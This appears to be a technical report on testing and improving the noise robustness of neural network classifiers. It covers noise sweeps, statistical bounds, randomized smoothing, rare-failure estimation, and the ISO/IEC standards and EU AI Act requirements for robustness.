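The noise in a stochastic network can be equally strong in all directions, or it can follow the way a particular disturbance changes the network's internal values. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing.

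They trained the network normally, fed it clean and disturbed versions of the same images, and recorded how the values in its second convolutional layer differed. They used these differences to compute a covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and which values vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, kept the weights up to that point fixed, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

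The shape of the noise matters, as an example with two internal values shows. Suppose the classes differ only in the second value, which is 1 or −1, and a disturbance changes the first value with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise with this shape leaves both classes 10 standard deviations from the boundary between them. Unshaped noise with the same total variance has a standard deviation of 1.42 in both directions and would put 24% of the second values on the wrong side.

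The table shows accuracy in two of the tests. "Separate strengths" means the noise has a different strength for each value but no correlation between values.

| Internal noise | Gaussian noise, level 4 of 5 | AutoPGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped, with correlations | 82% | 33% |
| Separate strengths | 70% | 8% |
| Same in all directions | 62% | 4% |
| None | 59% | 0% |

AutoPGD is an automated form of projected gradient descent. Here it could change each pixel by up to 0.16 of the full range. The two columns come from different networks because Preble and colleagues matched the shape of the noise to each disturbance and used stronger internal noise against the attack.

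Unshaped internal noise barely improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so internal noise isn't automatically useful. But this experiment, like the device study, lacks a comparison with noise training under Gaussian noise. Preble and colleagues tested noise training only against attacks, so the 82% could be better or worse than noise training would achieve. Against attacks of low to medium strength, noise training generally did better than shaped internal noise, and adversarial training did better still. In one test, adversarial training reached 74% and shaped noise 57%.

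Noise shaped by one natural disturbance usually protected poorly against others. Noise shaped by motion blur, rotation or a covered patch gave little or no protection against the others. The main exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, where noise shaped by either one protected well against the other. Noise shaped by Gaussian noise also worked about as well against attacks as noise shaped by the attacks themselves.

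Stronger internal noise significantly lowered accuracy on clean inputs. The method also needs matched clean and disturbed examples, and an engineer who has those could simply train on the disturbed ones. Preble and colleagues found similar benefits in a vision transformer but didn't test a residual network.

### Implicit residual networks

An implicit residual network aims for stability without adding noise. Reshniak and Webster (2019), in *Robust learning with implicit residual networks*, replaced the usual block with one whose output y satisfies

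y = x + F((1 − θ)x + θy),

where x is the input, F computes the correction and θ lies between 0 and 1. With θ = 0, this is an ordinary residual block. With θ = 1, the correction depends only on the output, so the software has to solve an equation to find y.

If the input is a single number and the correction is F(v) = −3v, an ordinary block gives y = x − 3x = −2x, which doubles the size of any disturbance. The implicit block with θ = 1 solves y = x − 3y, which gives y = x/4, so it shrinks the disturbance to a quarter. But the implicit block can amplify disturbances more than the ordinary one when the correction has the same sign as its input. If F(v) = 0.9v, the ordinary block multiplies a disturbance by 1.9 and the implicit one by 10. Reshniak and Webster therefore added a training penalty that pushes the corrections towards opposing their input.

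In a test on 1,000 MNIST digits with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, versions of ResNet-18 were 47.2% accurate with ordinary blocks (θ = 0), 64.7% with θ = 0.5 and 73.0% with θ = 1. At σ = 0.1, accuracy was 98.2% with ordinary blocks and 99.9% with θ = 1.

All versions scored 100% without noise, but the images appear to be the ones used for training. The test therefore measures how well the networks classify familiar digits under noise, and gives little evidence about new digits or how much noise resistance reduces accuracy on clean images. Solving an equation in every block also takes extra computation. Like the device study, this one includes no ordinary network trained with noise.

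### Removing the noise first

Denoising is meant to restore the clean input before classification. Wang and colleagues' network for Morse code images, which has a built-in noise-removal stage, did well. The network was also new in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much that stage contributed.

Denoisers built for a different disturbance can fail completely. Ford and colleagues found that two of the published defences against attacks they tested, a trained denoiser and a method that smooths images while preserving edges, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. A denoiser also leaves traces such as blurred lines, so a classifier trained only on clean images may still receive inputs unlike its training data. Retraining the classifier on denoised images would reduce that problem but would still require noisy training examples.

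### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | Cost in clean accuracy | Transfer to other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | A rough idea of the noise | 75.9% to 74.2% on ImageNet | Good for other pixel noise, harmful for fog and low contrast |
| Stochastic residual network | Noise between blocks, retraining | About 1.00 to 0.94 on the devices | Not tested on the devices |
| Shaped internal noise | Matched clean and disturbed examples | Grows with noise strength | Good between Gaussian and impulse noise, mostly poor elsewhere |
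| Implicit residual network | Extra computation in every block | Unknown | Not tested |
| Denoising | A denoiser suited to the noise | Unknown | Poor for defences designed against attacks |

Noise training is the sensible starting point because it has the strongest evidence and doesn't require changing the network. A more complex design is justified only if it beats a noise-trained network of the same size.

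Whether a loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often noise occurs. At σ = 0.1, the ordinary device network was still slightly better than the stochastic one, with an F1-score of 0.95 against 0.93, but at σ = 0.5 it was far worse. If a monitor receives a mix of clean spectrograms and ones with noise of σ = 0.5, the stochastic network makes fewer mistakes overall once more than about 6% are noisy. For noise of σ = 0.25, the threshold is about 12%.

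## Which tests would reveal the weakness before deployment?

Choosing between a network that is more accurate on clean signals and one that tolerates noise requires measuring how strong the noise will be in use and how accuracy falls as noise rises. The second measurement can require very few samples. A hundred noisy spectrograms would have revealed the 18-device network's collapse at σ = 0.5, because a classifier with 95% accuracy would almost never get only four of them right.

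### A noise sweep in seven steps

1. Measure the noise at the place where the system will run.
2. Decide in advance how much accuracy the classifier may lose at that noise level.
3. Hold out whole recording sessions for testing, so that no test example shares a session with a training example.
4. Add noise to the raw sensor samples, then process them with the same software that will run in use.
5. Raise the noise from zero to well past the measured level, and plot accuracy against the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).
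6. At every level, report the recall of each class and the share of predictions that go to each label.
7. Repeat the sweep with a network of the same design trained on noisy signals, and with several training runs of each network.

Engineers can start by measuring the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), recording the sensor's output with the device off and again with it on. The powers of independent signals add, so if the average power is 1 with the device off and 5 with it on, the device contributes 4, and the SNR is 4, or about 6 decibels. One recording isn't enough because the background changes as other equipment switches on and off. The "off" recordings are also useful as test noise because they contain hums and clicks that Gaussian noise lacks.

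To reach an SNR of D decibels for a signal of power P, the software adds Gaussian noise with

σ = √(P / 10^(D/10)).

A signal with a power of 4 has an SNR of 10 decibels when the noise has σ = 0.63. In a building, the noise is no weaker for faint devices, so it makes sense to use the same σ for all devices and report the SNR of each.

The second step prevents a developer from choosing a lenient pass threshold after seeing the results. The ISO/IEC (2025) draft standard on statistical methods for testing neural networks requires developers to set the threshold beforehand and justify it.

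White and colleagues ran this kind of sweep on their radio transmitters. They discarded every pulse with a measured SNR below 31 decibels, so the original recordings were cleaner than the mildest test level, 30 decibels. They also computed a confusion matrix at each level.

Their test was less strict in two other ways. They randomly split the pulses of a single session into training and test sets, and they kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on the test pulses. Using the same pulses to choose and evaluate the networks probably raised the scores a little. Engineers could use their dataset for a stricter test by training on one session or receiver channel and testing on another. The four channels use different combinations of antenna and amplifier.

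### The sweep applied to the 18 devices

Jha and colleagues carried out part of this procedure by measuring the recall of each class at three noise levels. If each class had 720 test images, the share of predictions for each label can be calculated from their figures.

| Noise level (σ) | Accuracy | Lowest recall of any class | Largest share for one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1.00 | 5.6% (all equal) |
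| 0.1 | 95% | 0.58 | 9% (class 7) |
| 0.25 | 47% | 0.00 | 39% (class 5) |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.00 | at least 90% (class 17) |

The other two columns already showed trouble at σ = 0.1, where an accuracy of 95% might have reassured a developer. The network missed 42% of one device's images and gave one label over 60% more often than it should have. Engineers can keep counting labels after deployment because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A sudden jump in one label's share is a good reason to check, though it could also mean that people are using the devices differently.

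Adding the noise to the voltage samples would have shown whether the test was realistic. Accuracy might collapse only at noise levels no building produces, or it might start to collapse at levels below those in ordinary buildings. The dataset's "off" recordings can't show which, because they contain the background noise of a shielded room. The noise would have to be measured in the building where the monitor will run.

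A noise sweep could also guide choices that a clean test can't, such as which type of spectrogram to use. Grimes and colleagues found that their network learned equally well from ordinary and logarithmic spectrograms. But sensor noise affects the two very differently, so one might work better than the other in a noisy building.

A noise-trained ResNet-50 would have separated the effects of architecture and training data. Testing on held-out sessions would have checked for a different weakness. Each device has two recordings, so one can train a network on the first and test it on the second. Sheets and colleagues did this and saw accuracy drop steeply between sessions, even though they had trained with noise. It is best to run the noise sweep on test data from both sessions. If accuracy is low only in the new session, the network probably relies on features of the old one. If it is low only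 at high noise levels, the cause is noise.

### What a run without errors can prove

A large number of test images doesn't make up for a small number of recordings. Suppose a classifier has an error rate p and the test examples are independent. It gets one example right with probability 1 − p, and all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a flawless run rules out every error rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

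(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a classifier makes no errors on n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. With 12,960 independent images and no errors, the limit is 0.023%, about one error in 4,300 images. With 18 held-out recordings and no failures, the limit is 15.3%, so the classifier could still fail on 15% of new recordings. One failure among the 18 would raise the limit to about 24%.

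The first limit is too optimistic for the device network. Its published scores are rounded, so it could have made up to three errors per class, or 54 in total, which would raise the limit to about 0.5%. More importantly, the images came from only 36 recordings, with an average of 360 test images from each. Neighbouring pieces of one recording are so similar that they add little independent evidence.

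To treat each recording as one trial, engineers must first define failure, for example as fewer than 95% of its half-second pieces being labelled correctly. They would then need 59 recordings without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. For the same total recording time, many short sessions are better than a few long ones. Three hundred one-minute recordings from separate sessions could lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1%, but thirty ten-minute recordings could lower it only to 9.5%.

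These limits apply only to the population that the recordings sample. The dataset contains one Linksys router, so even hundreds of recordings of it wouldn't show whether the network recognises another router of the same model.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve summarizes a noise sweep in a single line. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a way to compute one using only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights.

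The error measure is the Brier score for classifiers and the mean squared error for networks that predict a quantity. For each example, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the class scores and the correct answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), then halves the sum. Class scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class correct, give (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.07. The Brier score ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a completely confident wrong answer.

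Let E(σ) be the average error over the whole test set after one random draw of noise. Levene and Harris define robustness as

ρ(σ, α) = the smallest θ for which P(E(σ) ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the average error stays at or below the bound ρ(σ, α) in at least 95% of draws. Repeated random sampling gives an estimate of ρ at each noise level σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. σ is in units of each input's standard deviation, so a pixel that varies little gets little noise. The robustness curve plots ρ(σ, α)/E(0), the error bound divided by the error without noise.

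They then fit each curve with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped formula often used for growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here d is the lower level, a is the upper level, b controls the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. The error grows slowly up to the "knee", the point before c where the curve bends most sharply.

Levene and Harris tested small feedforward networks on five datasets. The table shows results with noise on every numerical input.

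| Dataset | Examples | σ at which the error doubles | σ at the knee | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 31 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination by country | 31 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 237 | above 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 1,000 (test) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In the MNIST test, the network labelled 97.9% of clean digits correctly. According to the fitted curve, the error bound was 1.2 times the clean error at σ = 0.1, about 5 times at σ = 0.25 and about 17 times at σ = 0.5.

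The robustness index in the last column is meant for comparing datasets, but it can mislead because it ignores how much the error increases. It rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, then measures how much of the noise range each curve lies below the others. The cancer-death network ranks first, even though its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's and its fitted curve rises to 242 times the clean error. The heart-disease network's error never doubles, yet it ranks fourth.

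Dividing by the clean error also makes a weak classifier look better. The heart-disease network has a Brier score of 0.106 without noise. A network that gave both answers a score of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, only 2.4 times as high, so the curve has little room to rise. Developers should therefore publish the actual errors next to the curve.

The method would have detected the device network's collapse, but not its failures on individual devices. It bounds the average error over a whole test set, and random variation nearly disappears in an average over thousands of images. If the network gets 5% of 12,960 noisy images wrong on average, the bound on the error rate is about 5.3%. That bound could be correct even if the network gets 42% of one device's images wrong.

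### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It guarantees that no change to the input smaller than a certain size, random or deliberate, can alter that result.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the move, and the share falls to

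Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means that r must be less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can label all possible copies, so the software uses a lower bound on p. If all 1,000 of 1,000 sampled copies get the same label, the formula for flawless runs gives p ≥ 0.997 at 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 2.75 = 1.37. Labelling 100,000 copies, all with the same result, would increase the distance only to about 2.0.

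A distance of 1.37 is small for a large image. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by one of 255 grey steps moves it a distance of 1.52. Continuous monitoring would also take a lot of computation, because with 1,000 copies for each half-second recording, the network would have to run 2,000 times a second.

The guarantee is only that the majority label stays the same, not that it is correct. For the ordinary device network at σ = 0.5, smoothing could certify "class 17" as a stable label for a router.

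### Estimating rare failures

A monitor that classifies half-second recordings would make an error about every six days even if its error rate were one in a million. Random sampling is an inefficient way to measure such a low rate. After N draws of noise, the relative uncertainty of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), where p is the error rate, so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million draws.

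ISO/IEC suggest methods from reliability engineering for this task, including multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. The method reaches a rare failure through a series of common events. A typical version starts with 1,000 noise patterns for one image and works as follows:

1. For each pattern, compute the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. A negative margin is an error.
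2. Keep the 500 patterns with the smallest margins.
3. Replace the other 500 with copies of these, and change each copy slightly at random. The changes must preserve the Gaussian distribution, and the margin must stay below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until half of the patterns cause errors.

Each round moves into a region half as probable as the last, so if it takes 20 rounds to reach the errors, their probability is about 1/2²⁰, or one in a million. With 20 small changes per copy, the method needs about 200,000 runs of the network instead of 100 million. The precision is similar if the copies explore the region well.

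The result is an estimate for one image and one kind of noise, and the method can miss a small group of errors that the shrinking margins don't lead to. ISO/IEC also note that statistical methods can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples but don't give proofs. An earlier part of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which can prove that a stated region contains no errors, find a counterexample, or end without an answer.

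Splitting was unnecessary for the device network at σ = 0.5 because its errors were common. Splitting becomes useful once a network has passed the ordinary sweep.

### Why attacks and noise need separate tests

An attack test measures how close the nearest error is, and a noise test measures how often random noise causes errors, so a network can pass either and fail the other. Sutton and colleagues' networks mostly failed under attack but not in random trials. An MNIST network trained to resist attacks did worse in noise than an ordinary one.

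Attack tests can also give a false pass. Most attacks follow the slope of the loss to find an error. Some published defences only flattened that slope, so the attacks missed errors that were still there. A noise test doesn't use the slope, and Ford and colleagues argue that it would have exposed these defences before publication. A noise test is also much easier to run than finding the exact distance to the nearest error, which can take too much computation to be practical for a large network.

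A network that passes tests for both random noise and adversarial attacks can still have other weaknesses. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had become more resistant to both after training on adversarial examples. Its accuracy on the lowest-contrast images was 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. A signal classifier could also be tested with a change in amplification, a slow drift and interference at a single frequency.

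### Faults in the test itself

The software that prepares noisy test images can change the test result. The noise-trained Inception network had 57% accuracy when the noise was applied in memory, but 10% on ImageNet-C's compressed files. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, the network labelled a noisy photograph "space shuttle" with a score of 99%. After compression, it labelled nearly the same picture "submarine" with a score of 52%.

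Compression also changed the results for corruptions other than noise. On photographs blurred as if seen through glass, the ordinary network's accuracy was 26% when the blur was applied in memory and 19% on the compressed files. Several earlier studies, including the one that introduced the benchmark, used the compressed files, so their figures aren't directly comparable with results for noise applied in memory.

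Compression belongs in the test if a camera sends compressed pictures to the classifier, but not if the classifier reads the sensor directly.

In signal tests, clipping, resizing and copying a spectrogram into three colour channels can change the effect of the noise. Engineers can first run the clean test examples through the whole procedure with the noise level σ set to 0. If accuracy changes, something other than noise is affecting the result. This check can't detect effects that appear only when noise is present, so engineers should also measure the noise in the final input.

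### What the standards and the EU AI Act require

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on testing the robustness of neural networks. The first part (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview of existing methods, and the second (2023) covers formal methods. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed the third part, on statistical methods, as under development with its enquiry vote closed.

The draft of the third part includes much of the procedure described above. It requires developers to identify the disturbances they expect, test each separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations. One of its examples is to add Gaussian noise to the input and measure the drop in performance. Test data should be as independent of the training data as practical. Developers should test again after moving the network to hardware with different numerical precision. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect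 new data and apply the same thresholds.

The developer sets the thresholds, and the choice of noise level matters just as much. If the allowed drop in accuracy were 10 percentage points, the device network would pass at σ = 0.1 and fail at σ = 0.25.

Two of the draft's suggestions could have made the device network look robust. One is cross-validation, which trains a network several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Similar scores on the left-out parts are supposed to suggest robustness. If the parts were random selections of spectrograms, each would contain pieces of the same 36 recordings, and the scores would probably all be close to 100%. The other is to treat confident predictions as a sign of robustness, but a network can confidently give the same wrong label to almost everything.

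In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. The article sets no noise level or minimum accuracy. Under it, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

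As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Other rules took effect on 2 December 2026, including a ban on certain AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

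Article 15 may never apply to many device classifiers. The 2026 regulation narrows "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk, to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A monitor that only reports which appliances are using power probably wouldn't qualify as high-risk on that ground, but one that shuts off dangerous equipment might.

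The detailed technical requirements are also unfinished. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for robustness. Developers who follow such a standard can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. The relevant document, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft, and DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for January 2027.
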